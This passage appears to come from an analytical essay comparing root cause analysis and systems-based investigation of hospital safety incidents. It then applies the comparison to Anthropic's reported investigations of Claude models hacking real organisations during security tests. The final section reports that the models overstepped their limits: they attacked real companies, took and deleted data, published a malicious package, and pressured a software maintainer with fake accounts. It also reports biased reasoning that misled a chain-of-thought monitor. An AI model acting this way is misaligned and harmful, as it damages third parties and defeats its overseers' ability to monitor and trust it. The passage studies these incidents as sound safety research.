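*Reducing wrong intraocular lens implants in cataract surgery* describes how a hospital in Singapore used SEIPS to address these errors. The researchers, who still used the term "root cause", concluded that the main one was the large variety of lens types and suppliers. After a series of changes, the rate of wrong implants fell from 4.91 to 2.54 per 10,000 operations. This is encouraging, but it represents only about three cases before the changes and ten afterwards, in a much larger number of operations. Near misses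 were far more common, so the fall in their rate, from 5.89 to 3.55 per 1,000, is better evidence. There was no comparison hospital, so something else may have caused the improvement.

A good RCA team could have thought of any of these remedies. The systems methods mainly make it harder to finish an investigation without asking about the software, the second site or the supplier.

### What PSIRF changed in England

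Before 2022, English hospitals mostly relied on root cause analysis (RCA) to investigate incidents. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* (Louch, Macrae and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 27 of 29 mental health trusts named RCA as their main method. The Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF) replaced the old rules in August 2022. NHS England accepts that RCA was also meant to examine systems, but thinks that in practice it encouraged investigators to look for simple chains of cause and effect.

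The largest change concerns which incidents to investigate. NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* abolished the category of "serious incident", and with it the fixed threshold for an investigation. Each hospital now studies its own incidents and complaints, and publishes a plan for the next 12 to 18 months showing how it will respond to different types. It can choose from several methods:

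- a full investigation of one incident or a group of similar ones
- a "swarm huddle", in which staff gather at the scene as soon as possible to work out what happened
- an "after action review", a guided discussion of what staff expected, what happened, why the two differed, and what they can learn
- a team review, for older incidents that staff no longer remember well

Hospitals must still fully investigate some incidents, notably deaths that were probably caused by problems in care. But they no longer have to fully investigate every "Never Event", a category of supposedly preventable incidents that includes implanting a lens other than the one selected. NHS England's *Never Events framework consultation 2024* gives a provisional count of 403 such events for the year to March 2026. Hospitals must still respond to each one in some way. For many other incidents, a hospital may simply record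 the event and talk to the people affected, provided it is already working on the known causes and checking whether that work succeeds.

PSIRF also gives patients and families a larger role. Louch and colleagues found that investigators under the old system could overlook what families had to contribute. Hospitals must now involve those who want to take part in an investigation and agree the timetable with them. Most responses should take one to three months, and none should take more than six. Families can also supply evidence. In HSSIB's case, the patient's daughter suspected that something was wrong when the surgeon came to the ward to check which eye he had operated on.

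### Where to stop, and who pays

Critics object that an analysis of the whole system has no natural end, because there is always another level above the last one. For example, *Taking a mixed-methods approach to collision investigation*, which analyses a collision in Bangladesh, adds two levels above national government, for national and international committees.

RCA has the same difficulty, as its "cause of mutual convenience" shows. Systems investigators deal with it by setting the scope in advance. For example, HSSIB decided not to examine "pooled" operating lists, in which a patient goes to the next available surgeon, although it had found that they prevented surgeons from choosing lenses early. Wong and Pawlicki mention a CAST analysis of electronic medical records that was useful even though it covered only two levels, both close to the front line.

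This reply answers the objection that systems analysis is worse than RCA in this respect, but it gives no rule for when to stop. An organisation can choose a convenient scope at the start as easily as a convenient cause at the end. A reasonable rule would be to go up another level only when the findings there might change the remedy, and to list what the investigation left out. HSSIB listed one such omission when it named pooled lists as a possible subject for a future investigation.

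A more serious objection is that these methods require time, training and money. Wong and Pawlicki report that healthcare staff find AcciMap fairly easy to learn but slow to use, and that they struggle with CAST's control diagrams. NHS England's new framework came without central funding, and some staff attended the training in their own time. By July 2025, 21,952 people had enrolled on HSSIB's introductory course and 6,598 had completed it. For most of them it was their only training in these methods, though HSSIB had never intended the course to equip people to use the tools unaided.

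Supporters reply that hospitals should do fewer investigations and do them better. PSIRF allows this, and a single national investigation can serve the roughly 125 NHS organisations in England and Wales that perform cataract surgery. This is a good answer to the objection that investigations take too many hours, but it does less about the shortage of skill, because a hospital gains nothing by replacing a poor RCA with a poor SEIPS diagram. Supporters also point to studies in which CAST identified more causal factors than RCA did for the same incidents. But a longer list of factors is at most a better explanation, and somebody still has to do the extra work and decide which factors to act on.

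### Many hands

The remaining objection is that if everybody contributed to an incident, nobody has to fix it. Peerally and colleagues call this "the problem of many hands". They use it to criticise root cause analysis (RCA), which tends to leave the hospital responsible even when a supplier made the faulty equipment. Systems analysis avoids this by including the supplier and the regulator, but those organisations may not accept responsibility.

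HSSIB's lens investigation is an example. It addressed its recommendations to the medical devices regulator, the health department and the Royal College of Ophthalmologists, the eye surgeons' professional body. It asked the College to set up a working group and establish standard processes for cataract surgery. In a reply published with HSSIB's *Insertion of an incorrect intraocular lens*, the College acknowledged its considerable expertise but said that it was not a regulator and that each hospital's medical director was responsible for good practice. This was correct, but a medical director can standardise practice in one hospital at most, and HSSIB had made the recommendation because practice varied so much between hospitals. According to the responses in HSSIB's *Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency*, the health department accepted the recommendation on digital alerts for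 wrong lenses and promised a strategy within six months.

Defenders of the systems approach reply that contributing to an incident, having a duty to fix it and deserving blame for it are separate matters. PSIRF, like the framework before it, keeps blame out of the investigation. An AcciMap or a CAST diagram can also make responsibility clearer, because it records who had the power to change each factor. This is a good reply to the worry that systems analysis excuses everyone, but a weaker one to the worry that problems won't get fixed, since a diagram cannot make anyone act. Systems investigators could apply RCA2's rule that every action needs an owner with the power to carry it out to factors outside the hospital. Where no such owner exists, as with the variation between eye departments, the report should say so and name the body that could create one.

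## Which investigations lead to learning: the evidence from hospitals

Supporters of systems-based investigation expect it to produce better remedies than RCA. Researchers have tested this mainly by reading finished investigation reports and classifying the recommendations. Their results suggest that these newer methods improve explanations of incidents but have so far done little to strengthen the remedies. A few studies have also counted later harm to patients, but they did not compare investigation methods.

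### Fourteen reports from one trust

The most direct comparison comes from a large mental health trust in England (a trust is an NHS organisation that runs services in one area). *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compares seven RCA reports from 2022 with seven systems-based reports from 2024, after the trust had adopted PSIRF. The newer reports were all that the trust completed that year, while the older ones were chosen at random from 28.

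The researchers scored each report on eight questions from an NHS review tool, giving 0 for little evidence of good practice and 2 for good evidence. The average rose from 1.09 to 1.73. (The eight separate scores printed in the paper average 1.14 and 1.79, a similar gain.) The score for involving the people affected by the incident rose most, from 0.86 to the maximum of 2. Scores for avoiding the language of blame and for treating human error as a symptom of wider problems also rose, but with so few reports these smaller gains could be due to chance.

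The remedies did not improve in the same way. The researchers sorted them into three levels, much like strong, intermediate and weak actions. The lowest level, "administrative controls" such as training and procedures, made up 82% of the actions in the RCA reports and 89% in the systems-based ones. The most common action in both groups was to remind staff of an existing policy or standard. One systems-based report recommended that professionals "should demonstrate in-depth professional curiosity", whereas the actions in the older RCA reports included buying lockers for staff's personal mobile phones.

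These percentages make the newer reports look worse than they are. The number of actions above the lowest level rose from 10 to 15, but their share fell because administrative actions rose much faster, from 47 to 121. On average, a systems-based investigation produced about two stronger actions and seventeen administrative ones, compared with one or two and seven under RCA. A trust that carried out every action would be slightly better off with the newer reports, but one with time for only a few might not be, because it would have to find the two stronger actions among nineteen.

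The two groups of reports also covered different kinds of incident. All seven systems-based investigations concerned non-accidental deaths or homicides. The RCA reports included four deaths, but also a medication error, an act of aggression and a patient whose physical health had deteriorated. A medication error probably offers more opportunities for redesigning equipment than a homicide does, so the mix of incidents alone could explain the lower share of strong actions in the systems-based reports. The trust had also cut the number of these investigations from 28 a year to seven, which may have improved the reports by giving investigators more time for each.

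The scoring tool is a further problem because it was designed for systems-based investigations. It includes a question on whether the investigators took a systems approach, and it gives marks for avoiding counterfactual reasoning (reasoning about what would have happened if something had been different). But RCA's removal test is counterfactual reasoning, so an investigator could lose marks for applying RCA correctly. Challinor and colleagues acknowledge that the tool suits RCA reports less well, and say they chose it to see whether the trust was meeting the standards of the new policy. The scores suggest that it was, but they are weaker evidence that the newer reports explained the incidents better.

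Both groups of reports often recommended sharing the findings with other staff. The systems-based reports more often linked these recommendations to a further review or action (15 of 19, compared with 2 of 9 in the RCA reports), which is an encouraging sign for later stages of learning. The study did not check whether the trust carried out any of the actions or whether patients were safer afterwards.

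### Three hundred Australian investigations

In a much larger study, *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025) examined 300 investigations of the most serious incidents in three Australian states, 100 from each. Almost every report claimed a systems approach, but investigators had adopted the language of systems thinking without its methods. RCA was the most common method, at 39%, and only four investigations used AcciMap.

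The researchers sorted the contributory factors by level, and 47% of the classifications concerned people, 19% the organisation, and 2% the external environment, such as government budgets. The figure for people includes the patient's medical condition and communication within the care team, so it does not measure blame. Factors about individual staff, such as their decisions, made up 17%.

Other figures in the study are more worrying. In 32 of the 300 investigations, investigators identified only factors that concerned people. In another 70, they identified no contributory factors at all, so they explained very little about the deaths, and in 29 of these they made no recommendations either. The median was two factors per investigation. Bowditch and colleagues contrast this with research on aviation incidents, in which specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment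 and each other) typically found 15 or 16.

Using a version of the VA ranking, the researchers rated 43% of the recommendations weak, 51% medium and only 6% strong. One investigation in five produced at least one strong recommendation.

These proportions had barely changed in about a decade. In *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (2018) rated all 1,137 recommendations from the 227 RCAs of sentinel events in the state of Victoria between 2010 and 2015. They rated 48% as weak, 44% as medium and 8% as strong. The comparison is rough because the later study covers two more states and several methods besides RCA, but it gives no sign that the spread of systems thinking strengthened the recommendations.

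Bowditch and colleagues think that focusing on individuals leads investigators to make weak recommendations. This is plausible, since an investigator who has found only a nurse's mistake has little to redesign. But they did not test whether the investigations that looked beyond individuals proposed stronger actions. They also could not judge AcciMap from four cases. Their results show that asking investigators to think about systems is not enough, but do not show what would happen if hospitals used the full methods.

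### What counts as weak

The gap between the English trust's 89% and the Australian 43% overstates the difference between their recommendations, because the two studies classify policy changes differently. Challinor and colleagues put every change to a policy in the lowest level, while the Australian researchers count the revision of an existing policy as medium. Revising policies was the most common type of recommendation in the 300 Australian investigations. Counting these revisions as weak would raise the weak share from 43% to about 62%.

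The share of strong actions is more consistent. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 11 studies covering 2,818 investigations in 171 hospitals. Of the recommendations that fitted the VA ranking, less than 7% were strong and 65% were weak. Training was the most common recommendation, at 27% of all 4,579, and another 14% were too vague to classify. However, the review includes the 2018 Australian study, so the two are not independent evidence.

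*Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) examined root cause analysis (RCA) reports from 43 public hospitals and institutes in Hong Kong. It found that most recommendations were weak, and that some had no connection to the root causes the investigators had identified. *Why Does Healthcare Root Cause Analysis Fail?*, a page from TapRooT, a company that sells a rival method, quotes a 2020 systematic review that similarly concluded that RCA helped hospitals find causes but not devise effective measures to prevent a repeat.

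All these studies assume that strong actions work better, but Lea and colleagues point out that the rankings mostly come from other industries and have little empirical support in healthcare. Some evidence favours actions ranked as weak. *Systems Thinking in Mental Health Patient Safety*, a literature review, cites before-and-after research that linked staff training and new policies to lower suicide rates. That research also linked the lower rates to staff turnover and incident reporting, so it does not show how much the training helped. It is still a reason to treat the rankings only as predictions.

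### From the report to the ward

Peerally and colleagues estimate that hospitals implement between 45% and 70% of recommended actions. The range is wide partly because hospitals often do not know which actions they have carried out. Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2014), in *Mind the gap between recommendation and implementation*, tried to find out at a Swedish university hospital. They interviewed the managers who had commissioned 55 investigations from 2008 to 2010, or their successors, about 254 recommendations.

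The hospital had completed or started acting on 45% of the recommendations and had not acted on 33%. Nobody could say whether it had acted on the remaining 22%. The researchers found that the hospital had no proper system for recording what had happened to a recommendation.

Management turnover made this worse. One chief medical officer had been responsible for 29 of the investigations, and the successor paid attention to only three of them. New department heads paid attention to 6 of 41 cases. One manager had not known about any of the investigations before the interview. RCA2's rule that every action needs a named owner helps only if someone takes over the action when the owner leaves.

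Systems-based investigation is likely to produce more recommendations for people outside the department where the incident happened, and these may be harder to carry out. The Swedish hospital acted on 47% of recommendations that a department could handle alone, 42% of those that needed help from elsewhere in the hospital, and one of the seven that needed an organisation outside the hospital. The researchers conclude that recommendations succeed when they stay "close in space". Their figures support this only weakly, because 47% and 42% are nearly the same and seven recommendations are a very small sample.

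Longer investigations did not clearly lead to more action either. The shortest took 12 hours of staff time and the longest took 150. The hospital acted on 45% of recommendations from investigations of up to 40 hours, 37% from those of medium length, and 52% from those of more than 80 hours. This weakens the argument that hospitals should do fewer investigations and do them better. The extra hours may have produced better recommendations, but the study did not assess their quality.

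In 19 of 50 cases, the incident prompted changes that the investigators had not recommended. In one, senior doctors considered the investigation "completely off target" and drew their own conclusions. In another, staff set up a small training course on their own initiative, and a manager thought care had improved as a result. A count of implemented recommendations leaves out this kind of learning. When care improves after an investigation, the improvement may also have come from the staff's own response to the incident rather than from the investigation.

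### Whether the harm happened again

Lea and colleagues found that preventing a repeat was the most common reason given for investigating, but none of the 11 studies they reviewed fully reported how often incidents recurred. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) came close. It reviewed 302 root cause analyses from a teaching hospital in New York State between 2001 and 2008, of which only 106 proposed any solutions. The most common of the 499 solutions were training (20%), process changes (19.6%) and reinforcement of an existing policy (15.2%).

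During those eight years, the hospital recorded 25 cases of an object left inside a patient and carried out an RCA after each. After a surgical team left a sponge behind, the investigators decided that "our counting policy is effective as written despite this occurrence". They named human error as a factor and proposed re-emphasising the policy at staff meetings. After another patient received a scan intended for someone with the same surname, the investigators had staff reminded of the correct procedure for identifying patients.

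Kellogg and colleagues argue that these incidents kept happening because the solutions were poor. The sponge case makes this plausible, but the repeated incidents do not prove it. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, and some objects would probably have been left behind even after an excellent investigation. To show that the RCAs had no effect, researchers would need to know how many cases would have occurred without them.

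The VA's record looks much better. Shah, Falconer and Cimiotti (2022), in *Does root cause analysis improve patient safety?*, reviewed ten studies of changes that VA hospitals made after RCAs, and all ten reported improvements. However, the studies were all retrospective and used different measures, and researchers are more likely to write up a success than a failure. Hospitals also tend to act after an unusually bad period. If a ward normally has four falls a month and makes changes after a month with nine, the next month will probably be better even if the changes have no effect.

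The evidence from one VA project is harder to dismiss. Since 2000, the VA had kept a database of RCA reports on suicides and suicide attempts in its mental health units. U.S. Medicine reports that a committee of doctors, nurses and technicians used it to write a checklist of physical hazards. Staff then checked every unit for hazards such as mirrors that could shatter and water that was too hot, so that the hospital could remove them.

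*Sustained Effectiveness of the Mental Health Environment of Care Checklist* (Watts, Shiner and colleagues, 2016) compares suicides in these units before and after the checklist was introduced. Before, there were 4.2 suicides per 100,000 admissions. Afterwards, the rate was 0.74, according to SPRC's *Mental Health Environment of Care Checklist*, a summary for people who work in suicide prevention. From 2011 to 2015, there was one such suicide across the 150 hospitals in the study. The rate per million days spent in hospital also fell, from 2.72 to 0.69, so shorter stays can't be the whole explanation.

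The VA had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so other changes in care may have contributed. But the fall in deaths was large and lasted for years. Deaths on a ward are also hard to overlook, which makes the count more reliable than most incident counts. Lea and colleagues warn that hospitals' reporting systems generally pick up only a minority of incidents. If a hospital persuades its staff to report more, the number of recorded incidents may rise even as patients become safer.

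The suicide project partly supports RCA, because the RCA reports supplied the list of hazards. Yet the VA had been investigating these deaths one at a time for years, and the large fall came only after it pooled the reports and had every unit remove the same hazards. The Singapore hospital that used SEIPS to reduce wrong-lens operations provides some comparable evidence for systems methods, though from far fewer cases. Neither project shows that one method is better than the other. Both changed working conditions across a whole service and then kept counting incidents.

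### Why better analysis still ends in weak remedies

Interviews with hospital staff suggest several reasons why understanding an incident better often doesn't help investigators propose a better remedy, although in principle it should.

Senior managers may prefer weak actions. Challinor, Berzins and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding adverse incident responses in mental health care*, interviewed 19 staff at two English mental health trusts that were starting to use PSIRF. All of them thought systems-based investigations were more robust, and none preferred RCA. But one said that executives had sometimes pushed back against wide-ranging recommendations when they could have had "individual supervision with the nurse". Another described investigators trying to predict what the local NHS body that oversees the trust would ask, instead of concentrating on making the service safe. A training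 session is cheap, and a manager can show an outside body that it took place, whereas redesigning a service takes longer and may need money that nobody at the trust controls.

Bowditch and colleagues cite research in which investigators doubted that anyone would carry out their recommendations, or felt pressure not to propose changes beyond their own health service. In the focus groups for *What are the experiences of team members involved in root cause analysis?*, one participant said that "gold standard" recommendations were sometimes impossible to meet for practical reasons. Another compared the work to a "revolving wheel" because the same problems kept returning, and suspected that other hospitals were reviewing them too. Each local team may see too few cases to justify an expensive remedy, even when the cases from all the hospitals together would justify it.

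Many investigators also lack the necessary skills. Australian teams were mostly clinicians, often with little training in human factors. They relied on interviews and documents, which readily show what individuals did but may leave out the ordinary conditions of the work. HSSIB's *Report highlights healthcare staff have welcomed shift* (2025) describes the same shortage of skills in England, where some organisations had invested much more in the new approach than others. HSSIB proposed giving investigators access to professional expertise and making the tools easier to use.

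Even skilled investigators have little guidance on how to get from causes to remedies. None of the 11 studies in Lea and colleagues' review reported a specific method for generating recommendations. Investigators can use SEIPS to find that a nurse had too many tasks, but not to decide which task the hospital should remove. An investigator who has spent weeks explaining an incident and has a day left for the action plan will naturally recommend training, because it fits almost any problem.

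Strong actions may also be harder to find in some services. Challinor and colleagues (2026) note that physical redesign works best against stable hazards. In mental health care, the risk often depends on a patient's changing state and a clinician's judgement. The VA could remove dangerous fittings from its wards but not from patients' homes. A low share of strong actions in a mental health trust may therefore be due to the kind of care it provides as well as to its investigators.

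Finally, hospitals are under little pressure to show that a remedy worked. An HSSIB document on recommendations from outside bodies notes that few require a formal response, and that nobody adequately monitors the actions that follow. One interviewee in Challinor and colleagues' study thought that trusts were good at introducing audits quickly but that "through time it gets lost". Another thought trusts should look harder at whether a new policy changes practice.

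Most of this evidence consists of what staff and researchers believe, and nobody has tested how much each explanation matters. In the English comparison, the trust's remedies did not become noticeably stronger as its reports improved, so poor analysis was probably not the main obstacle. Seven reports are too few to settle the point, but they suggest that training investigators will achieve little unless managers also give them the authority, money and time to propose better remedies than more training.

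### A study that could settle the question

The table compares the main studies by the four meanings of learning. A dash means that the study did not measure that outcome.

| Study | Better explanation | Stronger recommendations | Changes carried out | Fewer repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challinor and colleagues (2026) | Higher scores, on a tool that favours systems methods | No clear improvement | – | – |
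| Bowditch and colleagues | Often limited to people | 6% strong | – | – |
| Hibbert and colleagues | – | 8% strong | – | – |
| Lea and colleagues | – | Under 7% strong | – | No full data in any of 11 studies |
| Wrigstad and colleagues | – | – | Action on 45% | – |
| Kellogg and colleagues | – | Mostly training, process changes and reminders | – | Same types of incident recurred |
| Shah and colleagues | – | – | Reviewed only changes already made | Improvement in all ten studies, without a common measure |
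| Watts and colleagues | – | Removal of physical hazards | Checklist in use at VA hospitals | Large fall in suicides |

The first two columns need a different experiment from the last two. To compare explanations and recommendations, researchers could have two teams investigate the same incidents with equal training and equal hours, one using RCA2 and the other a systems method such as SEIPS. An editor would remove each method's name and typical vocabulary from the reports, and reviewers would then score them without knowing which method had been used. Supporters of both methods would have accepted the scoring scale in advance. This design would address three weaknesses of the English comparison, which involved different incidents, different amounts of time and a one-sided tool. Staff might give different answers in a second interview, so each team should go first in half the cases.

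To find out whether the investigation method changes outcomes, researchers would have to randomly assign hospitals to methods and follow them for several years. England is no longer a good place to do this, because PSIRF already applies to all NHS trusts. New South Wales might be better, because it permits four methods, including RCA and the London Protocol, and could ask hospitals to accept one chosen at random.

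The trial should also vary what happens after the report. Half the hospitals using each method would receive a budget for strong actions, a named person responsible for each action, with a replacement if that person leaves, and an independent check after a year. The other half would follow up in their usual way. Researchers could then compare the four groups to see whether the method matters, whether the follow-up matters, and whether a systems-based investigation helps only when somebody funds its recommendations.

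They would also need a type of harm they could count without relying on staff to report it. Wrong-lens operations might be suitable, because a researcher can compare the lens planned in a patient's record with the one implanted. But these errors are rare. Suppose surgeons implant the wrong lens in 5 of every 10,000 operations and the better approach halves this. By a standard calculation, the trial would need about 94,000 operations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more in practice because results within one hospital tend to be alike. Near misses are over ten times as common, so about 8,000 operations in each group might be enough. However, staff do not report every near miss, so somebody would have to watch the operations, and fewer near misses would not guarantee fewer injuries.

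The researchers should also record the hours each investigation takes and any new problems the remedies cause, which Lea and colleagues found existing studies rarely consider. A scanner that prevents wrong lenses but delays every operation also makes patients wait longer. If the methods prevented harm equally well, a hospital could reasonably choose the cheaper one, or the one that treats patients and staff better.

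## Model or surroundings: the Anthropic incidents that were diagnosed twice

In 2026, Anthropic published two investigations of the same incidents, giving researchers a rare chance to compare them. On 30 July, it disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests, and attributed this mainly to mistakes in how the tests were set up. On 9 September, it published a second analysis, which found serious faults in the models too.

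### Four tests that were meant to be sealed

The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, a standard way to measure hacking skills. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to find a secret piece of information, the "flag". Irregular, an outside company, had built the exercises. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misconfiguration.

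Anthropic began searching its records after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident on 21 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) adds a fourth, which staff found in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents but had apparently not published its findings by early December.

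| Model | What went wrong in the test | What the model did | How it described the outside systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | The model accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | Broke into a third party's system and read one person's data | Part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The fictional target had almost the same name as a real company | Attacked the company in four separate runs, took user data and, in at least one run, deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise |
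| Claude Mythos 5 | Login details inside the exercise gave access to the real internet | Published a malicious software package and entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's systems, then stopped | Simulated, and eventually real |

Anthropic is most concerned about the Mythos 5 incident. The model uploaded its package to PyPI, the public library where programmers get most Python software. PyPI removed the package less than an hour later, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. All 15 probably belonged to security companies that check new packages for malware, and one of them leaked the login details that Mythos 5 then used.

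### The case for blaming the test

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its task and tools. Alignment is how reliably a model acts as its developers intend.

There are strong arguments for this diagnosis. The prompt gave Claude false information on the point that mattered most. Realistic details did not prove the prompt wrong, because designers of security exercises add them on purpose. The task was to attack, and the prompt set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Suppose a film studio hires someone to break into the houses on its set and says they are all props. If one house at the edge of the set is real, the studio bears much of the responsibility for the break-in.

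The misconfiguration also passes the removal test. In September, Anthropic still believed that none of the incidents would have happened if internet access had been blocked as intended.

Some of the September experiments strengthen the July case. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up when it lost its target, and tried seven more times later in the run. The research model had no way to quit. Anthropic reran part of its transcript with a command for ending an impossible task and a promise that using it would carry no penalty. In every rerun, the model quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

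Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but attacked it on the assumption that the company had agreed to take part. When Anthropic replayed the moment of discovery with an added registration record showing that the business was years old, the model still engaged with the company's systems in about 67% of replays, compared with 69% without the record. A notice on those systems forbidding access cut the figure to 23%, and nearly all of that engagement was only reading. A direct note from the operator cut engagement to zero. One sentence about scope in the original prompt would therefore probably have prevented this incident.

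The July report did contain some awkward evidence about Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model reasoned that if the internet was real, publishing the package would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet was fake, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year. Anthropic concluded that the model had fallen "short of ideal behavior" but treated its belief that it was in a simulation as sincere.

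### What changed the diagnosis

By 31 August, Anthropic had partly revised its diagnosis. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, but still lists the misleading set-up as a contributor. The following day, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the *System Card* (2026) for its next models, citing the recent incidents.

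The September report calls the two problems biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify what the model is already doing. Recklessness means continuing with a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also admitted that in July it had made claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed. It had published the July report a week after starting its review, and had since used several other methods to check Claude's account.

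### Reading the reasoning and asking questions

Claude writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it acts, so investigators can read how it explained each step. In the Mythos 5 transcript, the model's reasoning described its tools' output as part of a simulation in 72% of cases and did not address whether the output was simulated in 27%. The model clearly recognised a sign of the real internet only three times, or in about 1% of cases.

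Anthropic showed each of these outputs to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript, to find out whether the model could tell the difference at all. The copies judged that 79% of them came from real systems.

The gap between 79% and 1% overstates the bias. The copies had to answer a direct question, which the original model did not. Unlike the copies, the original also had the context of the exercise, including the assurance that there was no internet. A model that trusts its instructions should classify more outputs as simulated. But as signs of a real internet accumulated over nearly 1,900 actions, Mythos 5 should have begun to doubt the prompt. It never systematically tested whether the internet was real. The research model did, and although it reached the wrong answer, it recognised 31% of the evidence from that period as real, compared with 66% for copies that saw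 each item alone.

Models do not write down everything that influences them in their chain of thought, and a biased account can also mislead automated monitors. Anthropic ran one of its newer monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript, and it flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

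Investigators can also stop a copy of the transcript at any point, insert a question, and see how the model answers. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at many points whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had decided to publish the package, it acknowledged this in up to 88% of its answers. The figure was about 15% by action 250 and close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. The model was becoming more certain that nothing was real, despite the evidence it was collecting to the contrary.

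The software twice replaced the long transcript with a summary so that the model could keep working. After the second replacement, acknowledgements jumped to about 40%, which suggests that the model's own earlier text did much to keep it certain. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often when the question included a promise that the operators would not read the reply. It did so in 27% of those answers, compared with 13% of answers to an ordinary question.

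When Mythos 5 conceded that there was some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases, the model withdrew the concession and claimed that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

Answers like these depend heavily on the wording of the question. In 75% of replies, Opus 4.7 answered that it had authorisation to attack the real company. When the researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live systems, the model answered every time that it did not. It might have reached that conclusion earlier if it had reasoned about it, or it may have been agreeing with a leading question, as the garden-shop chatbot agreed with its customer about the dog.

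### Running the incident again

Resampling avoids relying on the model's own account. Anthropic's researchers reran Mythos 5 from two points in its transcript, after editing the evidence to add signs that the internet was real, such as genuine certificate details. The first point came while the model was exploring the systems it could reach, before it had done anything harmful, and the second came just before it committed to publishing the package. At the second point, the model said that its target might be real in about 88% of runs with the added signs, up from about 11% without them, but the share of runs in which it acted outside the test stayed at about 45%. In one run, Mythos 5 wrote that the site looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

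This is the best evidence of recklessness, because the model noted the warning and carried on, but it does not show that Mythos 5 was indifferent to whether its targets were real. When the researchers added a line stating outright that the server was live on the public internet, the model never took its original route to publishing the package. In 22% of these runs, it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead. The model seems to have stopped only when it was nearly certain that a target was real, though a reasonable chance should have been enough.

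The researchers also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder came immediately before its next action, 55% when one turn came in between, 45% with two turns and 40% with three. It never stopped without the reminder. Hospital investigators would class a reminder as a weak action, and this one lost more than half its effect within three turns of a run that lasted hours.

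Resampling also undermined one of the more hopeful findings in the July report. The research model had stopped when it recognised a real company, and Anthropic had taken this as tentative evidence that more advanced models behave better. When the researchers reran the model from that moment, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. Anthropic had seen the model stop once and could not have known from that how unusual stopping was.

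The method has its own problems. The edits can look artificial, and another Claude model has to simulate the replies from outside systems. The reruns also begin partway through a transcript in which the model has already behaved badly, so it may simply continue that behaviour. Other AI models grade most of the results, and people can check only some of them.

Still, resampling can test whether another model in the same position would have done the same thing, which hospitals cannot test directly with people. Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 transcript with Mythos 5 and other models from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan. Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time. Most of the others held back in more than half of runs, and Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 did so every time. The model was therefore a contributory factor, as was the misconfiguration. But the reruns covered only one turn, and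 a model that holds back once may go ahead later. The results also differed between incidents, as Opus 5 almost never held back on the research model's transcript.

### Looking inside the model

Anthropic's remaining method was to examine the model's internal activity. One tool, the natural language autoencoder, translates patterns of activity into a paragraph of text. Another, the template lens, measures how closely the activity resembles the activity that usually comes before a particular word.

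Mythos 5 called its environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions. For 44 of these actions (19%), the autoencoder produced text indicating that something was real, although the model had not written this. The template lens detected traces of words such as "probably" slightly more often when the model called the environment simulated than in comparable passages (11.6% against 8.2%).

These results are weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not express. The autoencoder can make things up. It also described the model as rationalising in about 4% of the model's answers to follow-up questions, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the autoencoder may have been describing the text and not a hidden motive. Anthropic treats this evidence as inconclusive.

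Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them. This ranking is surprising, since trusting the chain of thought had misled the company in July. Resampling is probably the most useful of the four for deciding what contributed to an incident, because it lets researchers change one thing and measure what the model does.

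### The same model with the internet switched on

The July diagnosis relied on the prompt's false statement and the accidental internet connection. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in which it had deliberately given the models internet access. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), it had not told them to avoid using it.

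AISI ran one security challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts them in nine of the model's 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no harm. The Record reports that AISI accepted that its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree".

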